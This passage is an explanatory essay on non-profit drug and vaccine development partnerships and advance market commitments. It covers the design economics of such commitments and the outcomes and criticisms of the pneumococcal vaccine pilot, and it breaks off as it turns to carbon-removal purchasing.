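Aeras closed in 2018, and IAVI took over its tuberculosis vaccine programmes. That year, Aeras and the drug company GSK reported that another candidate, M72/AS01E, had roughly halved the risk of lung tuberculosis in adults already carrying the bacterium. A much larger trial began in 2024. If that trial succeeds, Aeras will have helped to develop an important vaccine.

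The dapivirine ring reached the market, and Spit and colleagues list it among 12 successes. The International Partnership for Microbicides (IPM) developed it so that women could protect themselves from HIV without a partner's cooperation. The ring is worn in the vagina and releases an HIV drug for a month. In 2016, two large trials found that it reduced infections by 27% and 31%. One trial found no significant protection among women aged 18 to 21, who also used the ring less consistently than older women.

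European regulators gave the ring a positive opinion in 2020, and WHO recommended it in 2021 as an additional choice for women at substantial risk. In December 2021, a month after the Dutch evaluation came out, IPM withdrew its American application because the FDA had indicated that the data were unlikely to support approval. Several African countries approved the ring. The Population Council, a non-profit research organisation, took over IPM's work in 2022.

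IPM had already halted work on six other products, partly to concentrate its limited money on the ring. Meanwhile, the drug company Gilead was developing lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection. In a trial that reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 women who received it became infected with HIV. Companies had a reason to compete with IPM, but not with DNDi on sleeping sickness, because HIV prevention has paying customers in rich countries.

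### Why MenAfriVac went better

The developers of MenAfriVac, a vaccine against group A meningitis, faced fewer unknowns. PATH and WHO began the project in 2001 with $70 million from the Gates Foundation. African health officials said their countries could not afford more than about 50 cents a dose, and the project adopted that limit before it chose a manufacturer. Large Western vaccine companies would not supply the vaccine at that price. The Serum Institute of India agreed to it, and the project helped the institute acquire the technology.

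The vaccine contains a sugar from the bacterium's coat attached to a protein, which makes the immune system respond more strongly. Companies had used the same principle in Hib vaccines since the 1980s, so the developers had good reason to expect it to work. They could also measure antibodies in blood samples and compare them with levels they knew to be protective, so they didn't have to run a trial that followed a huge number of people until some developed meningitis.

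Burkina Faso began the first nationwide campaign in December 2010. More than 300 million people across Africa's "meningitis belt" have since received the vaccine, and laboratories there have confirmed no group A cases since 2017. Other groups of the bacterium still cause epidemics, so PATH and the Serum Institute developed a vaccine against five groups, which Nigeria introduced in 2024.

Fixing the price first helped because most of the remaining work was in manufacturing, where the Serum Institute could estimate its costs. A promise to sell an HIV vaccine for 50 cents would have done little for IAVI, because no one knew how to make one.

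Developers of the successful products could also find out earlier and more cheaply whether their products worked. Fexinidazole worked in infected mice, and MenAfriVac's developers could rely on blood tests. The teams working on HIV and tuberculosis vaccines had no reliable early test, so review committees had little basis for stopping bad candidates before an expensive trial. IPM knew that its drug blocked HIV in the laboratory, but only a large trial could show how consistently women would use the ring and how well it would protect them.

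These are only a few cases, chosen with hindsight, so they can't prove a general rule. But they suggest that PDPs are better at developing products from established science than at making the underlying discoveries.

### Dependence on a few donors

All of these organisations have depended on grants. Using data from G-FINDER, an annual survey of funding for neglected-disease research, Spit and colleagues report that just 12 donors supplied 95% to 97% of PDP funding between 2015 and 2018.

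The survey's January 2025 edition, Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions*, puts total funding for neglected-disease research at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. Governments provided 63% of it, their lowest share on record. According to Impact Global Health, the Gates Foundation provided 83% of the philanthropic money, so a change in its priorities can affect the whole field. DNDi reports that the foundation's support for research on neglected tropical diseases fell 54% between 2016 and 2020.

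DNDi tries to limit its dependence on any one donor by capping each at 25% of its donations. But it can't control the conditions that donors attach. The share of its funding that DNDi could spend as it chose fell from 71% in 2018 to 52% in 2020. A PDP needs unrestricted funding so that it can move money from a weak project to a better one.

In 2025 the United States abruptly cut its funding. By March, the government had cancelled 80% of the programmes of USAID, its foreign aid agency, according to an expert's talk summarised by ASTMH (2025), a tropical medicine society. NIH, a major funder of medical research, ended hundreds of grants. Think Global Health (2025) reported that health aid from all donors fell by 21% between 2024 and 2025, and American health aid by 67%, or more than $9 billion. A year after the cuts began, it said many countries were still uncertain about their funding, although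 it welcomed a new US funding bill.

These percentages don't measure what PDPs lost in research grants, because most health aid pays for treatment and prevention. The G-FINDER figures don't either, because they stop at 2023. GHTC, a coalition that campaigns for global health research, has listed projects that the American changes disrupted, including a nasal COVID-19 vaccine, but the list doesn't show the total loss. Aid programmes also buy many PDP products, so PDPs can suffer indirectly if there is no money to buy, for example, a malaria drug that has passed all its trials.

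In June 2026 DNDi, MMV and GARDP signed an agreement to explore pooling their expertise and resources, mainly in research. They will also campaign together for the non-profit model. Luis Pizarro, who runs DNDi, had warned that aid cuts and changes in the drug industry were threatening that model at the same time. In *Global health is in crisis* (2026), he called for more investment in poorer countries' research capacity, among other changes.

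Some of the cooperation is already under way. DNDi and GARDP have shared office functions since 2016 and have a joint team for manufacturing problems. DNDi and MMV planned to set up a joint group in 2026 to help get medicines registered faster. Consultants to the Dutch government recommended in 2014 that PDPs share trial sites and logistics, but seven years later Spit and colleagues found that PDPs reported no broad coordination of trials.

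Sharing offices will save DNDi, MMV and GARDP only a limited amount. Management generally accounts for 8% to 10% of spending at the six PDPs in the Dutch evaluation. If the three organisations have similar management costs, halving those costs would offset a funding loss of only 4% to 5%. Sharing research staff and trial sites might save more, but the three work largely on different diseases and will still have to pay for separate trials.

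## How an advance market commitment works

Under an advance market commitment (AMC), donors promise to subsidise a future vaccine that meets a set specification, from any company that makes one. The companies raise the money for research themselves, and donors pay only once a vaccine works. PDPs, by contrast, need donors who will keep paying for years before anyone knows whether a product works.

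Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*, mainly with malaria in mind. A working group of economists, lawyers and health experts then turned the proposal into draft contracts in the Center for Global Development's *Making Markets for Vaccines* (2005). In its malaria example, poor countries would pay $1 and donors would add $14 for each of the first 200 million people vaccinated. After that, the company would have to keep supplying the vaccine for about $1 a person.

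### What each part prevents

The specification describes what the vaccine must achieve, such as how long it must protect a child against severe malaria, and leaves the method to the developer. Companies need this in writing beforehand, because a donor who defines success afterwards can refuse to pay. Under the working group's proposal, a committee could relax the requirements for a vaccine that nearly met them, but nobody could tighten them.

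The $14 is the top-up payment, which rewards the company for its research. Donors pay it on each sale, so to earn it, a company has to manufacture the vaccine and persuade countries to use it. A prize of the same total value could go to an inventor who never manufactured the vaccine.

In return for the top-up, the company accepts a cap on its later price. Without the cap, it could collect the subsidy and then raise the price for countries that had come to rely on the vaccine. Health ministries would foresee this and might never introduce the vaccine. A company that failed to supply at the capped price would owe damages or have to license the vaccine to other manufacturers. Barder and colleagues see this as a way to separate the reward for research from the price of access, which a patent links.

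The $1 co-payment tests whether countries want the vaccine. A vaccine could meet every written requirement and still be unwanted, for example because parents find a harmless side effect unacceptable. If donors had guaranteed to buy a fixed quantity, they might have to spend $3 billion on something nobody would use. The working group kept the co-payment small to avoid putting off poor countries, and it also let other donors pay it for them. Having other donors pay would weaken the test, since a health ministry has less reason to refuse a vaccine that costs it nothing.

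An independent committee decides whether a vaccine qualifies, because donors have an interest in finding that it doesn't. The working group wanted the committee to include scientists, lawyers, health experts and people who had worked in industry, and to have a budget that donors could not use to influence it. Donors could withdraw if the disease became much rarer, perhaps because of better insecticides. But a large majority of the committee would have to agree, and companies could challenge its decision in court.

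### When a company will invest

A company considering a malaria vaccine will invest only if

$$p \times N \times (P-c) > I$$

where *p* is its chance of success, *N* the number of people whose vaccination it expects to supply, *P* the price per person, *c* the production cost per person, and *I* its outlay on research and factories. All amounts are in today's values.

Suppose the outlay is $400 million, the chance of success is one in five, and production costs $1 a person. At the commitment's price of $15, the expected return after production costs is 0.2 × 200 million people × $14, or $560 million. This exceeds the outlay, so the company invests. It would break even at a price of $11.

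Without an AMC, this condition fails because of the hold-up problem. If the company expects the buyer to bargain the price down to $2 once the vaccine exists, the left side falls to $40 million and the company won't start. The AMC doesn't change the odds of scientific success, but it sets the price before the company spends its money.

Bargaining can also leave a company with too small a factory. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, modelled a company that receives a share *β* of the gains from each sale but pays the whole cost of its factory. Without an AMC, it stops expanding when

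$$v = c + \frac{k}{\beta}$$

where *v* is what the last dose is worth to the donor, *c* is now the production cost per dose, and *k* is the yearly cost of the capacity to make it. A donor that owned the factory would keep expanding until *v* fell to *c* + *k*. If production costs $3.50, capacity costs $1 and the company gets half the gains, the company stops when another dose is worth $5.50, whereas the donor would continue until it was worth $4.50. Some children therefore miss out on doses that are worth more than they cost.

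The working group based the size of the reward on what companies earn from other medicines. For 118 medicines introduced in the United States between 1990 and 1994, lifetime sales were worth $3.1 billion on average. Travellers, armies and private buyers might spend $850 million on a malaria vaccine, so the AMC had to provide about $2.3 billion. Paying $15 a person for 200 million people would provide that amount, after discounting for the years it takes to sell the vaccine.

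This may be more than most companies expect from a new drug. By the Center for Global Development's figures, $3.6 billion would fall between the 70th and 80th percentiles of drug sales, so a few best-sellers probably raise the average well above what a typical drug earns. But a malaria vaccine is probably harder to develop than most of those drugs.

Donors would also overpay if the vaccine would have arrived almost as soon without them. The working group estimated that buying it would cost less than $15 per DALY saved. If the AMC sped up development by only one year and adoption in poor countries by two, each additional DALY saved would cost $80 to $90, still below the working group's limit of $100. In *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (2005), Donald Light called the group's report "poor advice" for governments and foundations, although the consultation draft had listed him as a member.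 Kremer and colleagues cite him among critics who object to the cost of AMCs.

### How a monopolist could collect the whole fund with a small factory

The first advance market commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The Gates Foundation and five governments pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Companies already had suitable vaccines in late trials, so the money was mainly meant to get them to build enough capacity to supply poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who advised on the design as part of an expert group, found that the original plan gave a monopolist little reason to build that capacity.

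At a top-up of $3.50 a dose, $1.5 billion covers about 429 million doses. A monopolist making 50 million doses a year would collect all of it in 8.6 years. With a factory four times the size, it would take 2.1 years, but the total would still be $1.5 billion.

The calculation below compares the two factories at 5% interest. It assumes that production costs $3.50 a dose and that the capped price is also $3.50, so the company profits only from the top-up. Capacity costs $4 for each dose a factory can make in a year, the figure used in a simulation in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011).

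| | 50 million doses a year | 200 million doses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of capacity | $0.20bn | $0.80bn |
| **Original design:** top-ups collected | $1.5bn over 8.6 years | $1.5bn over 2.1 years |
| Value of top-ups today | $1.22bn | $1.42bn |
| Profit | $1.02bn | $0.62bn |
| **Money tied to capacity:** top-ups collected | $0.375bn over 2.1 years | $1.5bn over 2.1 years |
| Value of top-ups today | $0.36bn | $1.42bn |
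| Profit | $0.16bn | $0.62bn |

Under the original design, the company makes $400 million more by building the small factory. In the simulation by Snyder and colleagues, the most profitable size was 55 million doses a year, little more than a quarter of the 200 million that donors wanted. In Kremer and colleagues' model, the AMC has no effect on the size of a monopolist's factory, because the unspent money earns interest that eventually goes to the company, so the company loses nothing by waiting.

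The size of the problem depends on the cost of capacity. GSK's plant in Singapore cost about $1.40 per dose of annual capacity. Snyder and colleagues used a higher figure because a company with spare capacity may have to accept lower prices from rich countries. *Vaccine Procurement Contracts for Developing Countries* (Martin, Gupta and Natarajan, 2020) also cites the opportunity cost of committing capacity as a reason companies avoid poor markets. But even at $1.40, the most profitable factory under the original design would make only about 100 million doses a year.

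The expert group solved this by tying each company's share of the fund to the capacity it promised. A company that promises 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, can collect at most a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. Under this rule, each dose of yearly capacity costs $4 and brings top-ups worth about $7.11 today, so the company profits most by building the full 200 million. The pilot adopted this rule.

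The rule can also leave donors with no vaccine. If capacity costs more than $7.11 a unit, a company loses money on every unit and won't take part. In the simulation, a cost of $10 cut supply to zero, whereas the original design still produced 32 million doses a year. Supply also fell to zero when there was an even chance that countries would order no vaccine, because this halved the expected top-ups, leaving them below the cost of capacity. UNICEF therefore guaranteed to buy 20%, 15% and 10% of the promised supply in the first three years of the pilot. Snyder and colleagues report that guarantees of that size were enough to restore full supply in their model.

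It is less clear whether competition would have solved the problem without the rule. In the 2011 simulation, two manufacturers would supply 187 million doses a year under the original design and three would supply the full 200 million, because each wants to collect top-ups before its rivals do. In the 2020 model, adding companies does not make the original design more effective, because bargaining pays each company for what it adds to the total, and a larger factory adds nothing to a fund that rivals could use up anyway. Since the pilot had only two likely suppliers, relying on competition would have been risky.

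Kremer and colleagues found that, in theory, an even better contract would pay the top-up only if the company supplied the full amount the donor wanted. An American contract with Pfizer for COVID-19 vaccines came close to this, promising about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses. Donors could instead pay for the factory directly, but a company might take the money and build a poor one, or sell it for another use.

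### Close and distant targets

The pneumococcal vaccines were a close target, meaning that companies had nearly finished developing them. A malaria vaccine was a distant target in 2005 because it still needed scientific discoveries. With a distant target, the AMC also has to pay for research, and the size of the fund becomes more important than the way it pays out. Even the original design can persuade a company to do the research if the fund is large enough. Leaving aside the risk of failure, Kremer and colleagues show that the fund must satisfy

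$$F \geq \frac{R-\pi}{\beta}$$

where *R* is the cost of research and *π* is the profit, before research costs, that the company would make without an AMC. If research costs $600 million, the company would make $100 million anyway, and it keeps half of any gains from bargaining, the fund must be at least $1 billion. The fund is twice the $500 million shortfall because the donor's agent still negotiates the purchases, and the company expects to bargain away half the fund.

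The co-payment is also more important for a distant target, because nobody can describe a good vaccine precisely before knowing how it will work. Suppose the fund holds $1.2 billion and a company could make a useless product that technically meets the specification. It would save $600 million on research and still get $600 million, half the fund. A company that did the research would make only $100 million, even including its ordinary profits. In the model, the donor accepts this because it can't get its money back any other way and gains by sharing the fund with the company. A country that has to pay even a little for the useless product will refuse it, so the company gets nothing unless it does the research.

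When the target is close, companies know more than donors about production costs. The expert group interviewed people in the industry but could not narrow the range of likely costs much. In Snyder and colleagues' simulation, donors know only that the company's production cost is between $3 and $4 a dose. If donors capped the later price at $3.50, a company with high costs would refuse to take part, and average supply would fall to 164 million doses a year. A cap of $3.75 would restore the full 200 million and raise the net benefit from $7.5 billion to $8.7 billion, even though donors would usually pay more than necessary.

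If a vaccine is still years away, companies, like donors, may not know what it will cost to produce. Kremer and colleagues show that this can make it cheaper for donors than a vaccine that is nearly ready, even though they must also pay for research. But the research has to cost less than donors would otherwise lose because companies know their production costs and donors don't. That seems unlikely for a vaccine as difficult to develop as one for malaria.

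The two kinds of target also differ in who should bear the risk that countries won't order the vaccine. The 2005 working group left much of this risk with companies, because the developer of a new malaria vaccine has the most influence over how safe and convenient it is. Once a vaccine has nearly finished its trials, its quality is well known, and demand depends more on whether donors help countries introduce it. Snyder and colleagues therefore favour purchase guarantees for close targets.

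Politicians have reasons to prefer vaccines that are close to completion, even when more distant ones would do more good. Snyder told Statecraft that an AMC might raise the chance of a malaria vaccine from 10% to 20% and still have an 80% chance of failing, which would look like a loss. Companies with a nearly finished product also lobby harder than those with only an early idea. In a shorter paper on the pilot, Kremer, Levin and Snyder suggest launching several AMCs together, so that a quick success with one vaccine can sustain support for more difficult ones.

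### One winner or several

Kremer and Glennerster wanted to concentrate the reward on a single company because they were aiming for a first vaccine. The price cap would protect countries from a monopoly, and the contract could penalise interruptions in supply.

Sharing the reward weakens the incentive to be first. In the malaria example above, a company that expects to make all the subsidised sales values them at $560 million and would have to spend $400 million. It would still invest if it expected to keep 80% of the sales, but not 60%. At 60%, donors would have to subsidise about 240 million vaccinations instead of 200 million to get it to invest.

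But donors may regret relying on one company. A cap close to production cost has to last for many years, and a contract written in advance may not provide well for rising costs or a factory breakdown. The first malaria vaccine was also likely to be only partly effective, so the working group wanted to give companies a reason to improve on it. It proposed letting later vaccines share the remaining top-ups if the committee judged them better in some way. Companies that finished within about a year of the first would not have to pass this test.

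The pilot's donors wanted several suppliers from the start, to hold down prices and avoid shortages. This made more sense for pneumococcus than it would have for malaria, because the companies had already done most of the research and a smaller share of the market was less likely to deter them.

### Making the promise binding

Companies told the 2005 working group that public statements of support would not persuade them to invest. The group proposed two contracts. Any company interested in developing the vaccine could sign the first, which required little of it but obliged donors to offer the second to whoever succeeded. The second set the top-up, the number of subsidised vaccinations and the later price. Companies that signed the first contract early would have an agreement they could enforce in court before anyone knew which of them would succeed. If a vaccine was already close to being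 developed, donors could go straight to the second contract.

Donors must also be unable to take the money back. Otherwise, according to Kremer and colleagues, the original design does nothing to encourage investment, because donors will bargain as hard over the top-up as over any other spending. In the model, the fund therefore sits in an escrow account, where donors cannot use it for anything else.

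Governments regularly bind their successors, for instance by selling bonds that future taxpayers must repay, but their budget rules can make an AMC awkward. The Center for Global Development found that in the United States, money for an AMC would not count as spending until someone supplied a vaccine. But Congress would have to authorise the full amount at the start, and this could count against its yearly limit on new commitments. A programme already saving lives might then lose money to a vaccine that might never be developed. Congress could avoid this by raising the limit once or passing a separate law, if enough members agreed.

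In Britain, the aid department could sign an AMC without setting money aside, because accounting rules treated it as an ordinary contract for future supplies. This made the commitment easier to make, but ministers who had no part in the decision would have to find the money in their budget when the vaccine arrived.

Private foundations have fewer of these difficulties. They already keep most of their money invested, and that money can back an AMC while still earning a return. They also cannot pass a law cancelling the debt. Companies told the working group that a foundation among the sponsors would make the promise much more believable.

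The World Bank can hold donors' money and guarantee their payments. In the pilot, it agreed to make the scheduled payments even if a donor paid late or defaulted, so companies didn't have to judge whether each of the five governments would keep its word. The working group also considered using the Bank's own loans and grants to poor countries, but the Bank sets priorities for these only about five years ahead. It also gives each country a limited allocation, so a country that used it to buy the vaccine would have less for schools or roads. The group wanted the Bank to provide extra money for the vaccine, and it wanted other donors to help countries repay the loans.

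Bonds can provide money upfront when donors are willing to pay only over many years. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), set up in 2006, sells bonds to investors and repays them from governments' legally binding pledges, some of which last 20 years or more. The World Bank manages its finances. If a government pledged $100 million a year for 20 years and investors charged 4% interest, IFFIm could raise about $1.36 billion immediately. The government would pay $2 billion in total, so borrowing makes sense only if vaccinating children sooner is worth the interest.

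IFFIm's pledges also show how lawyers can work around budget rules. Donors pay less if recipient countries fall into long arrears with the International Monetary Fund. This condition let European governments count each payment as spending when they made it, rather than counting the whole pledge at the start.

IFFIm raises money to spend now, whereas an AMC for a distant target needs money at an unknown later date. Donors could combine the two by selling bonds only when a vaccine arrives and repaying them over the following decades. This would spare them a sudden large bill, though companies would still need a binding promise from the start.

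Even a fully secured fund may cover only part of what companies need to be paid. The pilot's $1.5 billion covered top-ups but not the basic price of $3.50 a dose, which comes to $7 billion for 200 million doses a year over ten years. Snyder and colleagues estimated that Gavi, the international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, would have to find $6.3 billion, about four times the size of the AMC fund. They suggest that donors to future AMCs also set aside money for the basic price, since a guaranteed subsidy is of little use to a company if the buyer can't afford the vaccine.

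## What the pneumococcal vaccine commitment achieved and why few have followed

The pneumococcal AMC ended in 2020, after helping to bring the vaccine to 60 countries. Finance ministers had originally hoped to tackle harder diseases. According to VAX Report's *G7 nations endorse vaccine market mechanism*, the G7 approved a pilot of about $1 billion in 2005 that was meant to lead eventually to vaccines against AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis.

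### Why donors passed over malaria

In 2006 Malawi's health minister chaired an expert committee that compared six candidates for the pilot: HIV, human papillomavirus, malaria, pneumococcus, rotavirus and tuberculosis. In recommendations that Gavi published, the committee called all six priorities but chose pneumococcus. Supporters argued that a pneumococcal AMC would save lives quickly and that donors could measure its effect on companies' investment. A malaria AMC was much more likely to end without a vaccine.

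Prevnar, a pneumococcal vaccine, had been on sale since 2000 at about $180 for three doses. It protected against seven strains common in rich countries. WHO estimated that pneumococcus was still killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Snyder told Statecraft that Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, and GSK would probably have completed their late-stage trials of broader vaccines even without the commitment, because rich countries would pay well for them.

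The pilot could therefore show whether an AMC leads companies to build factories, but not whether it leads them to attempt a difficult discovery. Gavi (2006) reported that the committee had also recommended exploring a second AMC, for malaria, to test the effect on early research. Donors never set one up, but WHO still recommended GSK's malaria vaccine in 2021. Light credits push funding with getting GSK to start trials of the vaccine after 15 years of leaving it undeveloped.

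### Five rounds of contracts

Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion on 9 February 2007. The foundation's share was only $50 million. The donors signed the legal agreements in June 2009. The 73 eligible countries could take part if they already gave at least 70% of infants the standard vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Companies would receive $7 a dose at first, and half of that was the top-up. Countries paid as little as 20 cents of the basic price, and Gavi paid the rest.

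The first tender was for 60 million doses a year. UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, received four offers, but WHO had accepted only GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines for review. In March 2010 each company promised 30 million doses a year for ten years. Each promise was 15% of the 200 million target, so under the capacity rule each company could collect 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That money covered a top-up of $3.50 a dose on the first 64 million of each company's 300 million doses, which averaged 75 cents a dose over the whole contract.

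The table shows all five rounds. The Serum Institute's figure of 10 million doses is calculated from the capacity rule and the institute's $75 million share. The other figures come from Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019.

| Signed | GSK, doses a year | Pfizer, doses a year | Serum Institute, doses a year | Money from the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
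| March 2010 | 30m | 30m | – | $450m |
| December 2011 | 18m | 18m | – | $270m |
| July 2013 | 24m | 26m | – | $375m |
| April 2018 | – | 19m | – | $142.5m |
| June 2020 | – | – | 10m | $75m |

By 2019 Pfizer had cut its basic price from $3.50 to $2.90, but only for four-dose vials. It charged $3.30 for single-dose vials, and GSK charged $3.05. Competition does not fully explain the cuts. Gavi got Pfizer's first reduction, in 2013, by guaranteeing payment for 80% of the doses it had contracted for the next few years. MedAccess later used a similar guarantee to lower the price of pretomanid.

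A much cheaper vaccine arrived only at the end of the commitment. WHO approved the Serum Institute of India's version in December 2019, about five years later than planners had expected. The institute agreed to supply it at $2 a dose, 43% below the original cap, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower income countries* (2020). *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reported that donors moved all the remaining money to a COVID-19 fund two days after the institute signed. By subtraction, this was about $187 million.

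### Who got the vaccine

UNICEF bought 7 million doses in 2010, 58 million in 2012 and 164 million in 2016. Purchases then levelled off before falling by 14% to 139 million in 2020, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Pneumococcal Vaccinations Decreased During 2020* (2021). Gavi had expected some countries to use up their stocks that year, so the fall does not necessarily mean there were fewer vaccinations. In the 73 eligible countries, the share of children receiving all three doses rose from 1% in 2010 to 48% in 2018, overtaking the rest of the world.

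Supply ran short in the early years. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) reports that a shortage of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. MSF blames forecasts that were too low. But an independent evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), found that forecasts were consistently too high, which left manufacturers with unsold stock and reduced their trust in Gavi. The two findings may reflect different periods, since demand exceeded supply at first but never reached 200 million doses a year.

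UNICEF also bought less than its long-term forecasts called for, to leave money for new manufacturers. This probably didn't cause the early shortages, because UNICEF took every dose that companies offered for 2012 and 2013. But critics who want both faster supply and more competition are hard to satisfy, because UNICEF could not use the money it saved for the Serum Institute to get more capacity from Pfizer or GSK.

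India, by far the largest eligible country, did not start using the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. Kremer, Levin and Snyder think a lower co-payment might have been better. By their calculation, dropping the co-payment of 20 cents a dose would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of vaccinations by 5%, and India's participation could have raised it by about 53%. A 9% chance of bringing India in would therefore have justified making the vaccine free for every country. But they don't show that the co-payment kept India out, and the 2021 evaluation describes such decisions as complex and specific to each country.

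### How much the commitment achieved

The vaccines themselves work. In Kenya, severe infections from the strains that GSK's vaccine covers fell by 92% among children under five, and the vaccine cut X-ray-confirmed pneumonia by 48%. The most quoted estimate, that pneumococcal vaccines had saved 700,000 lives by 2020, was a projection equivalent to about three deaths averted for every 1,000 children immunised. Gavi's earlier *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* estimated that the vaccines had averted 230,000 to 290,000 deaths by the end of 2015.

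Kremer, Levin and Snyder also cite a 2011 estimate that vaccination would cost only $83 per DALY saved. Their own inputs imply about $80. Donors paid about $5.05 per dose: the $3.50 price, an average top-up of 75 cents and $1 for delivery, minus the 20-cent co-payment. Each dose saved about 0.063 DALYs, or 23 days of healthy life. A study in Kenya estimated a higher cost, $153 per DALY, once Gavi's support ends.

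The figures of 700,000 lives and $83 are for the vaccine itself, and part of its benefit would have come without an AMC. Gavi had already decided in 2006 to offer the vaccine. GSK and Pfizer spent about $500 million on factories, but the 2021 evaluation found that they had at least partly planned this beforehand. Officials in the countries that adopted the vaccine often knew little about the AMC. Kremer, Levin and Snyder acknowledge that nobody knows when or at what price companies would have supplied the vaccine without an AMC.

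They therefore compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. For each year after a vaccine's introduction, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide. The ratio reached one almost five years sooner for pneumococcus than for rotavirus. If it had risen as slowly as it did for rotavirus, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. At three doses per infant and 0.063 DALYs averted per dose, more than 12 million additional DALYs would have been lost.

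An outside reviewer tried other vaccines as comparisons and found even lower coverage, so the result does not depend on choosing rotavirus. He also thought the DALY estimate might be too high, because pneumococcal disease had already been declining in poor countries for two decades. The economists replied that they had left out any benefit from earlier development. That benefit was probably small, since neither evaluation found that the AMC had noticeably sped up research on new vaccines.

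The starting date is a bigger weakness. Kremer, Levin and Snyder count from 2008 for pneumococcus, although Prevnar had been on sale since 2000. Gavi (2020) has the same problem. It told its board that poor countries received the vaccine one year after rich ones, compared with a typical delay of ten years. This is true of the newer vaccines, which were the first to suit poor countries. But Gavi and its partners had already spent years preparing for a pneumococcal vaccine, and WHO had recommended one before the AMC began, so some of the speed probably came from that work.

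Even so, the AMC may have been good value. If it caused the whole difference from rotavirus, the $1.24 billion in top-ups paid to GSK and Pfizer, plus about $0.9 billion to buy and deliver the additional doses, would come to about $170 per DALY. If it caused only a tenth of the difference, the cost would be about $1,050 per DALY. Both are below the $1,638 that WHO's standard would have counted as highly cost-effective in these countries, but above the 2005 working group's limit of $100.

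According to the 2021 evaluation, the AMC also encouraged Pfizer and GSK to develop four-dose vials, which take up less refrigerator space and made the vaccine cheaper to supply. Both companies had to change the formulation and run new clinical studies.

### Whether $3.50 was too much

MSF's main complaint is that the AMC paid GSK and Pfizer more than necessary. The two companies received 82% of the fund. An executive at the Serum Institute of India said he had always expected "maybe a few crumbs left for us." MSF argues that donors could have set a lower price if they had obtained better information about costs and hired more people who understood the industry. It also objects that the contracts did nothing to transfer technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

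Light had predicted some of this in 2005. He thought only big Western companies could afford to spend heavily for years before receiving any money, and he wanted milestone payments to help smaller ones. He cited a study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which found that companies spend only 6 cents more a year on vaccine research for each permanent $1 rise in expected yearly revenue. He also quoted the economist Andrew Farlow, who compared the promotion of Kremer's ideas to the way drug companies sell "wonder drugs", emphasising the benefits and burying the problems.

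Light did support purchase commitments for vaccines that already existed or were nearly ready, so the pilot was closer to his advice than to Kremer's original plan for malaria. But Light wanted donors to pay less per dose because others had already paid for much of the research.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder reply that manufacturing cost is the wrong test. A company may refuse a price above its costs if it fears that richer countries will demand the same deal. In 2020, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more a dose, and the US government paid $137. If companies had refused, children would have lost far more than donors saved. At the price donors actually set, companies took part. Donors should have preferred $2 only if the chance of refusal was below

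$$\frac{1.50\,h}{0.063-3.55\,h}$$

where *h* is the number of DALYs that a dollar could save elsewhere. The $1.50 is the saving per dose, and $3.55 is the full cost to donors of a dose priced at $2.

They conclude that a mere 4% risk of refusal was enough to justify $3.50. The result depends heavily on how donors would have used the savings:

| Cost per DALY of the best alternative | Risk of refusal that justifies $3.50 |
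|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25% |
| $100 | 55% |

The first three rows come from the paper's appendix, and the last applies the same formula to the working group's limit. The paper describes the 4% in its main text as based on WHO's standard, but that standard gives 1.5%. The 4% corresponds to an alternative costing about $650 per DALY.

Donors could not have been 96% sure that companies would accept $2, so the designers' argument is strong if the savings would have gone to ordinary health programmes, but much weaker if they would have gone to something as cost-effective as the vaccine. Paying $1.50 less for each of the 1.65 billion doses that GSK and Pfizer agreed to supply would have saved about $2.5 billion, before accounting for the companies' price cuts. Donors could also have offered a price between $2 and $3.50. Both companies later accepted about $3, and the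 designers concede that at least one would probably have taken part for less.

### Why few others have followed

Seventeen years after the launch, the Center for Global Development counts only a handful of later AMCs. It blames their high cost, the time they take to design and the shortage of institutions that can run them. The pneumococcal AMC took more than two years to turn pledges into legal agreements. The 2021 evaluation found that its complicated contracts were expensive to manage and hard to adapt, and that many people thought the World Bank's financial services cost more than they were worth.

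The first donors also came together under unusual conditions. Snyder credits a few determined people in finance ministries and an economic boom that left governments with money to spare. The financial crisis then squeezed aid budgets just as the contracts began. He said the coalition, which included both Russia and Britain, "may never happen again." COVAX, the international programme for COVID-19 vaccines, used the AMC name but made its offers to individual manufacturers.

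Researchers have proposed ways to fix the pilot's weaknesses. *Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)*, a plan for new tuberculosis drugs, would pay more for a drug that met more of its target product profile, and would set each country's price according to what that country could afford. This would give companies a reason to improve on the minimum, whereas the pneumococcal AMC paid the same top-up for any vaccine that qualified. But several governments would have to agree on how much a better drug is worth, which would make the plan even harder to set up.

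### Buying carbon removal by the tonne

The main example outside medicine is Frontier, a group of buyers led by the payments company Stripe. It has committed $1.8 billion to companies that permanently remove carbon dioxide from the air. Removing a tonne benefits everyone and gives the buyer nothing to use or resell, so the ordinary market for removal is small.

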